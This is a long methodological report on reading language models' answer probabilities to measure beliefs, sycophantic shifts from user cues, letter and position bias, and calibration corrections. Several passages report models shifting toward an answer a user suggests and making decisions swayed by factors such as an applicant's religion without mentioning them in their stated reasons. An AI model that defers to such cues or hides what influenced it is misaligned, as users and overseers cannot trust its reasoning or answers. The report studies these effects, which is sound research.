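# Output token probabilities as evidence of model beliefs and hidden influence

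## What answer probabilities are, and what they can show that an answer cannot

A large language model, the kind of program that runs chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each item in a fixed vocabulary comes next. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, it writes one letter, but the same calculation gives a probability for every option's letter. These probabilities, scaled to sum to 1, form the model's answer distribution.

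The probability distribution over possible answers contains more information than the answer alone. A model that puts 0.55 on B and a model that puts 0.98 on B will usually both answer B, but a much smaller shift in probability would change the first model's answer. A hint in the prompt can also shift the probabilities substantially without changing the answer.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

The items in a model's vocabulary are called tokens, and they can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. Meta's Llama models, for example, split "depression" into "de" and "pression" (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024, *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*). The probability of the word is then the probability of "de" times the probability of "pression" after "de". An option letter such as B is normally a single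 token (a label token), so the probability of the whole answer can be read at one position. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) chose multiple-choice questions for this reason in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Free-text answers would have needed a second model to grade them, and that model's behavior would have affected the measurement.

For each token the model first computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

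p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

where z(i) is the logit of token i and n is the number of tokens. Suppose the logits of A, B, C and D are 12.00, 13.70, 12.92 and 12.00. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so we may subtract 12 from each. The exponentials are then about 1, 5.5, 2.5 and 1, their sum is about 10, and the probabilities come out at 0.10, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.10.

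In a real model, the softmax runs over the whole vocabulary, so some probability goes to tokens that are not options, such as "The". Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, therefore divide each option's probability by the total for all the options. Yao and colleagues apply the softmax to the option letters alone, which gives the same result.

The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position. A setting called temperature controls the pick. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at higher temperatures it draws more evenly. With the distribution above, a model at temperature 0 writes B every time. At temperature 1, about 55% of the option letters it writes are B.

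Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability or "logprob". The log-probability of 0.55 is −0.60 and that of 0.10 is −2.30. Logarithms turn products into sums, which is convenient for answers several tokens long. The difference between two options' log-probabilities is the log odds of one against the other, here 1.70 for B against D. It equals the difference between their logits (13.70 minus 12.00), because both probabilities have the same denominator.

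### Base models, instruction-tuned models and the chat template

Developers first train a model only to continue text, which produces a base model. Further training on requests and good responses, often followed by training on human preferences, produces an instruction-tuned model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since lists of questions are common in its training text. An instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

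Before an instruction-tuned model receives the user's words, software wraps them in a chat template, a set of markers that show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or the system (standing instructions that the user does not normally see). The wrapped text ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the next token is the first token of the reply. A researcher who wants the model to give an answer letter immediately can also write the start of the reply. Yao and colleagues wrote "Answer:" there and read the logits at the next position.

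The template is part of the model's input. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small instruction-tuned models questions about themselves, with and without the template. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 53 percent of replies with the template and 36 percent without it, although the weights were identical. The corresponding base models produced them in 12 percent of replies. The template may have a milder effect on option letters. Yao and colleagues ran every model in both formats and found that the template neither created nor removed the behavior they were studying, though some of the extra confidence in two of the instruction-tuned models depended on it. Two people can therefore measure the same model correctly and get different distributions because they used different formats.

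### Two examples

A researcher might ask a model a four-option question whose correct answer is B, once as it stands and once with an added remark in which the user suggests D. Such a remark is a cue, meaning something in the prompt that points to an option without being evidence for it. A well-informed user's opinion is some evidence, so whether their remark is a cue depends on the case. The figures below are invented.

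| | A | B (correct) | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, no cue | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | B |
| Example 1, user suggests D | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | B |
| Example 2, no cue | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | C |
| Example 2, user suggests D | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.40 | D |

In Example 1, comparing answers shows no effect from the remark, even though the probability of D tripled. Most of that increase came from C. The correct option, B, lost only 0.05, so a researcher who looked only at B would also have concluded that the remark hardly mattered.

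In Example 2, the answer changes from one wrong option to another, so accuracy doesn't change. The probability of B, the correct option, stays at 0.30. A score based only on the correct option therefore shows no effect, even though D gains 0.25 and becomes the answer. Detecting such a case requires looking at how the probability is divided among the wrong options.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, object to answer-change tests for this reason. Under such a test, a word that moves an option from 49 to 51 percent counts as an influence, but a word that moves it from 1 to 49 percent does not. In one of their trials, Llama 2 70B judged whether a sentence about a carriage and four horses supported the claim that the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" moved 0.7 of the probability between the three possible verdicts, by one of several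 measures of the shift. Sun and Zhang, who use language models to simulate shoppers, raise the same problem with price cuts. The simulated choices overstate the model's sensitivity to price if a cut raises the probability of choosing a diaper brand from 0.49 to 0.51, and understate it if the cut raises that probability from 0.01 to 0.49.

Yao and colleagues ran experiments very similar to the examples. They gave thirteen versions of open models, from base models to released assistants, each question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The *gap* is the log odds of the model's own answer against the option the sentence names. The *push* is the amount by which the sentence reduces the gap. A *flip* occurs when the named option becomes the answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

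In Example 1, the user's cue reduced the gap between B and D from 1.70 to 0.51, a push of 1.19. This removed 70% of B's lead, but the model still answered B. If the model had started with B at 0.40 and D at 0.20, a gap of 0.69, the same push would have put D ahead. A flip count would include only the second case, although the cue shifted the gap by the same amount in both.

This matters for real models because their gaps differ so much. On questions that a model answered correctly on its own, Yao and colleagues found that the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between its least and most firmly held answers, while the gap, its lead over the runner-up, grew several-fold. Training after the base stage multiplied the gap by two to twenty. As a result, instruction-tuned models flipped less often than their base models when the remark came before the question, even though they were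 pushed no less. A researcher who counted flips would have wrongly concluded that they were more resistant to suggestion. The main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and every figure comes from one token with no reasoning before it. But the inequality between push and gap is arithmetic, so it holds for a model of any size.

### Hidden influence and the word "belief"

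A hidden influence is a factor that changes a model's answer or answer distribution but that the model doesn't mention in what it writes. If the model in Example 1 adds a paragraph of reasons for choosing B and leaves out the user's remark, the remark is a hidden influence, even though the model did not follow it. A hidden influence is not necessarily a fault, and the model need not intend to conceal it.

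In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) give a stricter version, which they call "unverbalized bias", for yes-or-no decisions. They compare pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute and keep the pairs where the model's decision changes. The attribute qualifies if those changes favor one side by more than chance would explain and the model cites the attribute as a reason in no more than 30 percent of those pairs. Dismissing the attribute as irrelevant also counts as citing it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its written reasons, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage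 points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. Because this test considers only changed decisions, it would miss Example 1, which the wider definition includes.

When a model's response doesn't mention a cue, the cue may have decided the answer or had no effect, and one has to measure the shift in the answer to find out which. In the experiments of *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), three models didn't mention an inserted answer in 73, 93 and 87 percent of their visible responses, and 88, 72 and 61 percent of those responses gave the inserted answer. When the insertion was instead a made-up piece of evidence, only 9, 15 and 2 percent of the responses that didn't mention it gave the option it favored.

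Many researchers describe an answer distribution as what the model "believes". For now, this report uses "belief" to mean only how likely the model is to give each answer relative to the others, and sets aside the philosophical question of whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. Sun and Zhang similarly use "model belief" to mean the rescaled distribution over the options. They call the term a convenient label and take no position on whether models have beliefs.

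A model's readiness to give an answer now does not determine how it will respond to the next piece of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. An observer with no initial leaning who has seen one head in two tosses, and another who has seen twenty in forty, both give heads a probability of 0.5. One more head moves the first to 0.60 and the second to about 0.51. Li and colleagues also showed nine language models either a written-out record of 64 tosses or a summary of its counts, and measured how many new tosses the resulting prediction was worth. The correct figure is 64 in both cases. The models' figures ran from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the summary, and the largest models came no closer than the smallest. So the gap in Example 1 shows how large a shift it takes to dislodge B, but not how large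 a shift a given piece of evidence will produce.

### Three questions asked of the same numbers

People use answer distributions to find out what a model will say, how likely it is to be right, and what moved it.

Answer probabilities most directly indicate what the model will say. Sun and Zhang prove that when the program samples at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary, the probability of each option, averaged over many runs, equals the share of runs that choose it. In their pricing experiment, reading the probabilities gave a sufficiently accurate estimate with as little as a twentieth of the computation that counting choices needed. This forecast assumes that the model answers with a letter. Yao and colleagues let their models continue writing and found that the written letter matched the most probable one in at least 98.5 percent of cases, except for two base models that sometimes wrote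 no letter. The forecast also applies only to the question as asked. When Mondal and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics and asked for the chance that a hospital worker had anxiety, it assigned 99.96 percent probability to the correct option. When it had to complete a conversational reply from the same statistics, it named anxiety as the most likely condition, but then calculated a 10.54 percent chance of anxiety and a 14.56 percent chance of burnout.

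A model's probability of giving an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is right, because always giving the most likely answer is the best strategy even when that answer is far from certain. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate this with a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, a forecaster who wants to be right as often as possible always says heads, so the probability of saying heads is 1 but the probability of being right is 0.6. Training that rewards good responses encourages this behavior. A base model has a different problem, since it follows what people write, and people seldom mention the color of a banana unless it is green. In the released models that Yao and colleagues tested, the median probability of the top answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above the models' accuracy. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who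 wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it in words or figures, though they concede that the probabilities current models state are often poor.

A single distribution cannot show what influenced the model's answer, because everything in the prompt and the training shapes it. Identifying an influence requires comparing two prompts, and the comparison is less informative the more the prompts differ in other ways. Yao and colleagues tested a neutral sentence, "One of the listed options is", followed by a letter. It raised the named option's probability by between 50% and 100% of the increase produced by a professor's endorsement. In Example 1, some of the rise in D from 0.10 to 0.30 may therefore come from the letter merely appearing in the prompt. Nobody can attribute the whole rise to the user's opinion until someone runs the question with a neutral mention of D.

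## How to read a distribution over the answer options

A researcher can obtain an answer distribution in six ways, from reading the probabilities of the option letters to asking the same question hundreds of times and counting the answers. The methods can give different distributions for the same model and question, so a comparison with and without a cue has to use the same method for both.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) give an example of how large the disagreement can be. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, whether a certain label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1. They summed to 0.74 on average when read from the first token of the reply, and to 1.05 when the model wrote its probabilities out as numbers.

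### Scoring the label tokens

The most direct method reads the probabilities of the label tokens at the position where the model gives its answer.

1. Write the prompt so that the next token should be a label, either by asking for a letter only or by prefilling the reply with words such as "The answer is".
2. Read the token probabilities at that position and add up the variants of each label. "B" and " B", with a space in front, are different tokens but the same answer.
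3. Add the totals for all the options. This sum is the option mass, and the researcher should record it.
4. Divide each option's total by the option mass, so that the results sum to 1.

Li, He and Li took the 100 most likely tokens, stripped the spaces and added up the probabilities of those that matched a label. For yes-or-no questions they ignored case, so "Yes" and "yes" counted together. For option letters they kept upper and lower case separate, which is sensible because "a" is also an English word. Even a capital "A" may be the start of "A patient with these symptoms", and you can't tell from its probability alone whether it is the option letter or the word.

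The option mass matters because rescaling hides it. In the invented figures below, two prompts produce the same answer distribution.

| | A | B | C | D | Option mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, letter with a space | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.09 | |
| Prompt 1, letter without a space | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | |
| Prompt 1, total | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Prompt 2, total | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
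| Either prompt, rescaled | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | |

With the first prompt, only 3% of the probability goes to tokens that are not labels. If replies that open with a letter keep to that letter, the model chooses B in 53% to 56% of its replies. With the second prompt, 96% of the probability goes to words such as "The" and "Based", which open a reply in full sentences. Those replies might all choose B or never choose it, so B's share could be anything from 2% to 98%. The rescaled 0.55 describes only the few replies that open with a letter, and the researcher should discard it and change the prompt. The small numbers are also unreliable, since the 0.004 for A could consist entirely of replies that begin with the article "A".

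A cue can change the option mass (the total probability on the answer options) as well as the answer. If a user's remark lowers the option mass from 0.97 to 0.60, perhaps because the model now tends to begin by responding to the user, the rescaled distributions with and without the remark describe different portions of the model's replies. A researcher who reports a shift should therefore report the option mass both with and without the cue.

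There is no agreed minimum for option mass, the total probability a model puts on the answer options. In the experiments of Li, He and Li, the median was 0.968, and keeping only readings of at least 0.8 hardly changed their main result. But on questions asking whether either of two labels applied, 30% of the readings fell below 0.8. Dropping those readings cut the average inconsistency between the answers from 0.34 to 0.28, so low option mass had accounted for part of the inconsistency.

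Label-token scoring is the best starting point for measuring a shift. It gives the whole distribution in one run of the model, has no sampling error, and can show changes in probability far smaller than 0.01. Its main weaknesses are that models favor certain letters and positions, and that the first token may not match the answer the model would write.

### The space before the letter

Many researchers end the prompt with "Answer:" and read the probabilities for the next token. They can leave the space after the colon out of the prompt and read the probability of " D", or include the space and read the probability of "D". *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 open-weight models and found that published work and standard evaluation software are divided over which convention to use.

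Every model scored higher on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, when the space before the answer letter was part of the letter's token rather than the end of the prompt. Most of the gains were small. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 61.5 to 63.9 percent. The largest was on another test, HellaSwag, where Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 percent. The placement of the space also changed which model came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3 to 81.9 percent with the space in the prompt, but trailed it by 82.6 to 83.2 percent with the space in the letter's token.

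Calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right, usually improved too. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. This error fell from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B, but rose from 3.9 to 4.9 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

A likely reason is that a tokenizer normally puts the space and the letter in "Answer: D" into one token, so a prompt that ends in a separate space is an unusual input. Adding up the probabilities of each letter's variants does not fix this, because the input has still changed. The problem disappeared when the labels were numbers, because the models' tokenizers separate the space from a digit in either case. *Mind the Gap* recommends reading the space and letter as one token. When comparing two prompts, it matters even more that both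 end in exactly the same way.

### Scoring the full text of each option

A researcher can also compute the probability that the model would write each option in full, without using letters. This is the product of the option's token probabilities, as with the word "depression" earlier. The options need not appear in the prompt, so the method suits base models and avoids any preference for particular letters. It requires one calculation per option and a model that can score text the researcher supplies, which usually means an open-weight model.

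Long options are at a disadvantage because each additional token multiplies the option's probability by a number below 1. Suppose "ibuprofen" has two tokens with probability 0.3 each, and "a low dose of aspirin" has five tokens with probability 0.5 each. The products are 0.09 and 0.031, which rescale to 0.74 and 0.26. A common correction divides each option's log-probability by its number of tokens and converts the result back, giving the average probability per token. The two options then score 0.3 and 0.5, or 0.38 and 0.62 after rescaling, which reverses their order.

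Which version to use depends on the purpose. The uncorrected figures are the model's actual probabilities of writing those words. Correcting for length loses that meaning and favors options whose later words follow almost automatically from the earlier ones, as "York" often follows "New". If the options differ much in length, the researcher should compute both versions and check whether the conclusion holds for both. When the answers are fixed labels of a few tokens, the uncorrected sum is the natural choice. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) used it for the ordinary models in its comparison, adding the log-probabilities over each complete answer label and then rescaling.

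A model's probability for one answer can also be split among different wordings. Suppose the question is where someone washed the dog, and the options are "bathtub" and "garden". The model gives 0.35 to "bath", 0.20 to "bathtub" and 0.30 to "garden". Of the two options, "garden" scores higher, although the model gives the bath a total of 0.55. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*: different wordings of one answer compete for a fixed amount of probability. To correct for it, they divided each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, so that an option gains nothing from being a common phrase.

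The option mass limits how much such competition can distort the comparison, because unlisted wordings can hold at most the probability that the listed options don't. In the example, the listed options hold 0.50, and the remaining 0.50 could belong to either of them. That is more than enough to overturn garden's lead of 0.10. In the first row of totals in the letter table, B leads C by 0.29 and only 0.03 is left over, so reassigning it could not change the winner.

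Putting more probability mass on the answer options does not always make a model's answers more accurate. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested this with six models and three datasets in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They raised the mass by listing the options in the prompt and adding as little as one worked example, which eliminated the effect of competing wordings in most cases. But for some models this left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, as did corrections like the one Holtzman and colleagues proposed. High option mass makes a reading interpretable but does not make the answer better, so researchers should use it to reject bad readings, not to choose between two good prompts.

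### Asking about each option separately

In a multiple-choice distribution, the probability of one option can rise only if the probability of others falls. Asking about each option separately removes this constraint. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues gave a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read the probability of the token for "true", which they called P(True). For a multiple-choice question, the researcher repeats this for each option.

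The four figures need not sum to 1. Two options at 0.9 suggest that the model considers both acceptable, and four options at 0.05 suggest that it considers none of them acceptable. An ordinary answer distribution cannot show either state. If a user's remark raises the probability of D in that distribution, separate questions can also show whether the model now favors B less or only favors D more.

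The drawback is that the probabilities can be inconsistent with each other. Li, He and Li used 160 texts for which exactly one of three labels was correct, so the "yes" probabilities for the three labels should sum to 1. Qwen3.8-27B's summed to 0.71 on average, because the model leaned toward "no". For the label "entailment", which means that one statement follows from another, its average probability was 0.11 for the claim that the label applied and only 0.42 for the claim that it did not. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rejected both a statement and its negation.

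Rescaling brings these figures closer to the probabilities the model gives when it sees all three labels as options, but does not make them equal. In the same experiments, the average difference per label fell from 0.131 to 0.085, so the two formats measure somewhat different things. Asking the negated question as well, and averaging the probability of "yes" to one with the probability of "no" to the other, would cancel a constant lean toward "no". Li, He and Li also found some errors that vary from item to item, which this averaging would not cancel.

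### Asking the model to state its probabilities

The researcher can ask the model to write a probability for every option, preferably in a fixed format that software can read. If the numbers do not sum to 1, the researcher can rescale them. This method works with any model that produces text, including one that reasons before answering, and does not require access to token probabilities.

The numbers a model states are often coarse. In experiments by Li, He and Li, Qwen3.8-27B's 960 stated answers took only eight distinct values, and 70% of the answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. Answers this coarse could easily hide B's fall from 0.55 to 0.50 in Example 1, and they might show D's rise from 0.10 to 0.30 as a sudden jump or not at all. Averaging over several replies can help if the replies differ.

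However, the stated probabilities were more consistent than the first-token ones. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.1 in 12% of pairs for stated probabilities and in 67% for first-token probabilities. Stated probabilities are therefore a reasonable choice for estimating how likely an answer is to be right, but a poor one for detecting small influences. A cue that leaves them unchanged may still have changed the probabilities of the answer letters.

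### Typed-decision models

A typed-decision model returns probabilities over a set of answers that the user specifies in advance, and writes no text. The first to attract wide attention was Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes a new architecture and a training method aimed at calibrated probabilities. Most language models are instead trained to produce text that people prefer or that a program can verify.

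The user supplies a "state", meaning the text or data to judge, together with one or more questions. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev answers three types:

- A *choice* question returns the chosen option, a probability for every option and a confidence score.
- A *score* question does the same for the ordered levels of a rating scale.
- A *noul* question returns one number from 0 to 1 for how likely a statement is to be true. The name is short for Bernoulli, as Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, explains, after the probability distribution for yes-or-no outcomes.

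Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) reports Jev's answers to questions about a support ticket on failed payouts. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team was the right recipient, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund.

A choice question thus gives an answer distribution directly, with no label variants to add up. But the researcher can't use option mass to detect that none of the options fits, so it may be worth declaring "none of these" as an option. Probabilities from separate noul questions, like those from P(True), don't necessarily sum to 1, but they err by summing to more than 1 rather than less. For the three exclusive labels of Li, He and Li, Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average.

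Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places, and identical requests do not always return the same figure. Li, He and Li sent each question twice and found an average difference of 0.012, so a single pair of requests cannot establish a shift of 0.01 or 0.02. Repeating requests is cheap, as their 3,360 requests cost less than eight cents in total.

Other companies soon offered the same kind of system. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* documents one for use inside databases. OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available in October 2026, and built it with the GPT-6 Luna model, according to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). The API's three answer types match Jev's. In an example in Willison's *Release* (2026), the API gave a probability of exactly 0.0 when asked whether a photograph contained any mammals. That value can't be converted to log odds, because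 the logarithm of zero is undefined.

One limitation of typed-decision models for research on influence is that their probabilities may not carry over to a chat model, even a closely related one. Seven of the eight typed-decision models that Li, Wang and colleagues tested were made from ordinary open-weight models, and they often behaved differently from their originals. When the researchers reordered the options, Qwen3.8-27B changed 24% of its answers, while d3, a typed-decision model made from it, changed 5%.

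The other limitation is that the output includes no explanation. Willison objects that if Jev marks a message as spam, its output doesn't show which part of the message was responsible, and that a single number could hide a bias against job applicants. Such a model produces no text, so its output never includes a description of what influenced it.

### Which models return token probabilities

With an open-weight model, a researcher can read the logit of every token in the vocabulary. *Mind the Gap* tested only open-weight models because companies that offer their models solely through an online interface don't provide all the logits. Some return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, and OpenAI's interface returns up to 20 at each position.

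The top twenty tokens are usually enough for four options if the option mass is high. A label missing from the list is at most as probable as the twentieth token. If that token has a probability of 0.0003, the missing label's probability is between 0 and 0.0003. That range is narrow enough for most uses of the answer distribution, but it leaves the label's log odds unknown, so the researcher would miss a cue that raised its probability from 0.000001 to 0.0002.

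According to OpenAI's documentation at the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 could return log-probabilities only with reasoning turned off. Anthropic's interface for its Claude models did not offer them. Such rules change between model versions, so a researcher should check the current documentation and send a trial request to the exact model, with the reasoning setting that the study will use. If log-probabilities are unavailable, a typed-decision service from the same company is not a substitute, for the reason given above, and the remaining options are stated probabilities and sampling.

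### Sampling answers and counting them

If token probabilities are unavailable, the researcher can ask the same question many times in separate conversations and count how often the model chooses each option. The temperature should be 1, because a lower temperature exaggerates the share of the most likely option. The researcher should also count replies that choose no option, for the same reason as recording the option mass. Sampling has the advantage of measuring the answer the model writes, even after long reasoning.

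Its disadvantage is random error. If the model chooses an option with probability p, the share observed in n samples has a standard error of

√[p(1 − p) / n]

If an option has a probability of 0.10, its observed share of 100 samples has a standard error of 0.03, so a share between about 0.04 and 0.16 would be unremarkable. An option that never appears in 100 samples could still have a probability of up to about 0.03, because an option with that probability would be absent from about one in twenty sets of 100 samples.

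Comparing two conditions takes more samples, since both shares are uncertain. A common standard is a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists (the study's power). The number of samples needed in each condition is then approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities without and with the cue, and 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two standards.

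| Probability without the cue | Probability with the cue | Samples per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | about 680 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | about 200 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | about 60 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | about 1,560 |

In Example 1, about 60 samples with the user's remark and 60 without it would probably be enough to detect the rise in D. Detecting the fall in B would take about 1,560 samples per condition, because the change is small and random variation is greatest near 0.5. Label-token scoring would show both changes with one run per condition.

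These numbers apply to a single question. A researcher who only wants the average effect of a cue can spread the samples over many questions, with a few per condition for each question. The error should then be estimated from the variation between questions, because a thousand samples from one question give little evidence of how the cue would work on another.

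## Correcting for letters, positions and the list of options

A model's raw probability for B depends on the content of option B, but also on how readily the model writes the letter B and how much it favors the second item in a list.

In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering from research papers, the system got 84 percent of 50 multiple-choice questions right, but it chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. D was also the last option, so a single order could not show whether the system favored the letter or the position. Separating the two requires varying letters and positions independently, which *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) did with 3,000 responses per model and survey question.

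Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, traced most of the effect to the letters. They measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 percentage points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that B could appear anywhere in the list, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. Some other models still clearly preferred certain positions. If the letters stay in alphabetical order, each letter always has the same position, so one correction can remove both biases.

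Newer models still show the bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved every correct answer in MMLU to A, then to B, C and D. When the models answered directly, the accuracy gap between the best and worst letter was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3 1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5, but this doesn't help a researcher who reads the first token, because the model hasn't reasoned yet.

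### Averaging over option orders

The simplest correction is to ask the same question with the options in several orders and average the probabilities of each option's text. Using every order would be ideal, but four options have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. Most researchers therefore use cyclic rotations. Each rotation moves every option one letter along, and the last option returns to A. With four options, four rotations put each option at each letter exactly once.

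Suppose the options in Example 1 are iron, copper, zinc and tin. The first row below is the distribution without the user's remark, and the other rows are additional made-up readings.

| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | iron 0.10 | copper 0.55 | zinc 0.25 | tin 0.10 |
| Rotated once | tin 0.08 | iron 0.30 | copper 0.39 | zinc 0.23 |
| Rotated twice | zinc 0.19 | tin 0.25 | iron 0.21 | copper 0.35 |
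| Rotated three times | copper 0.24 | zinc 0.46 | tin 0.15 | iron 0.15 |

The model answers copper in three orders and zinc in the fourth, where zinc is B. Copper's average is (0.55 + 0.39 + 0.35 + 0.24) / 4, or 0.38. Zinc averages 0.28, iron 0.19 and tin 0.15. Copper still leads, but by 0.10 instead of 0.30.

An average can hide differences between the orders. A model that always puts all its probability on A would give each option an average of 0.25, the same as a model that is undecided in every order. Researchers should therefore report how much the probabilities differ between orders. If the prompt contains a remark such as "I think the answer is D", they must also change the letter in each rotation so that the remark still refers to tin.

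### Estimating the preference and dividing it out

Asking every question four times is expensive. The alternative is to estimate the preference once and remove it from single readings.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) estimated a model's bias toward particular labels by giving it an input with no content. The prompt showed GPT-3 one film review labeled "Negative" and one labeled "Positive", then asked it to label "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50 percent, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 percent. The paper's correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the "N/A" input and rescales the results to sum to 1. A review with 0.65 for "Positive" would drop to 0.53, since 0.65/0.618 is 1.05 and 0.35/0.382 is 0.92. "Calibration" here means removing this bias, rather than matching probabilities to accuracy. The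 method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

For option letters, one would replace the question and all the option texts with "N/A", so that only the letters differ. But an empty input can also introduce bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both the sentence and the question are replaced with "N/A", they match, and the model leans toward "entailment".

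PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses real questions instead:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, for example 5 percent, and ask each one in every rotation.
2. For each letter, average its log-probabilities over the rotations, convert the averages back to probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1. Every option has stood at every letter once, so the options' contents contribute equally to all the letters, and any remaining difference is a preference for letters.
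3. Average these preferences over the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by the preference for that letter, and rescale.

In the table of rotations, step 2 gives 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.19 for D, or 0.15, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.20 after rescaling, so this model strongly favors the letter B. If the whole sample gives the same rescaled figures, dividing the original reading by them gives 0.67, 1.38, 1.00 and 0.50, which sum to about 3.54. The table shows these results after rescaling, along with the same correction for the prompt with the user's remark.

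| | A | B (correct) | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter preference | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | |
| No cue, raw | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | B |
| No cue, corrected | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.14 | B |
| User suggests D, raw | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | B |
| User suggests D, corrected | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.40 | D |

The corrected distribution without the cue is almost the same as the average over four orders. With the cue, the correction changes the most probable answer from B to D, because B had been ahead only due to the model's bias toward the letter B.

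On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, PriDe reduced the standard deviation across letters by an average of 5.6 percentage points over 20 models, using 1.15 times the computation of asking each question once. Four rotations reduced it by 8.6 points, using four times the computation. PriDe reduced it less because it assumes that the letter preference is the same for every question.

### How often answers change, and which letters they favor

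Two corrections can reduce option bias equally by one measure and still have different effects. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows why, using 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. The researchers asked each question with the options in every rotation and counted how often the model chose each letter. A common bias score is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of those choices.

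If a model sticks to one option in all four rotations, its answers fall once on each letter, so that question cannot make the shares uneven. Only questions whose answer changes with the order can do so. The score is therefore exactly a product:

bias score = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen option changes between rotations. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among those questions alone. The product of the two is 0.02 both for a model that flips on 40 percent of questions with a skew of 0.05 and for one that flips on 10 percent with a skew of 0.20, although the first is far less stable.

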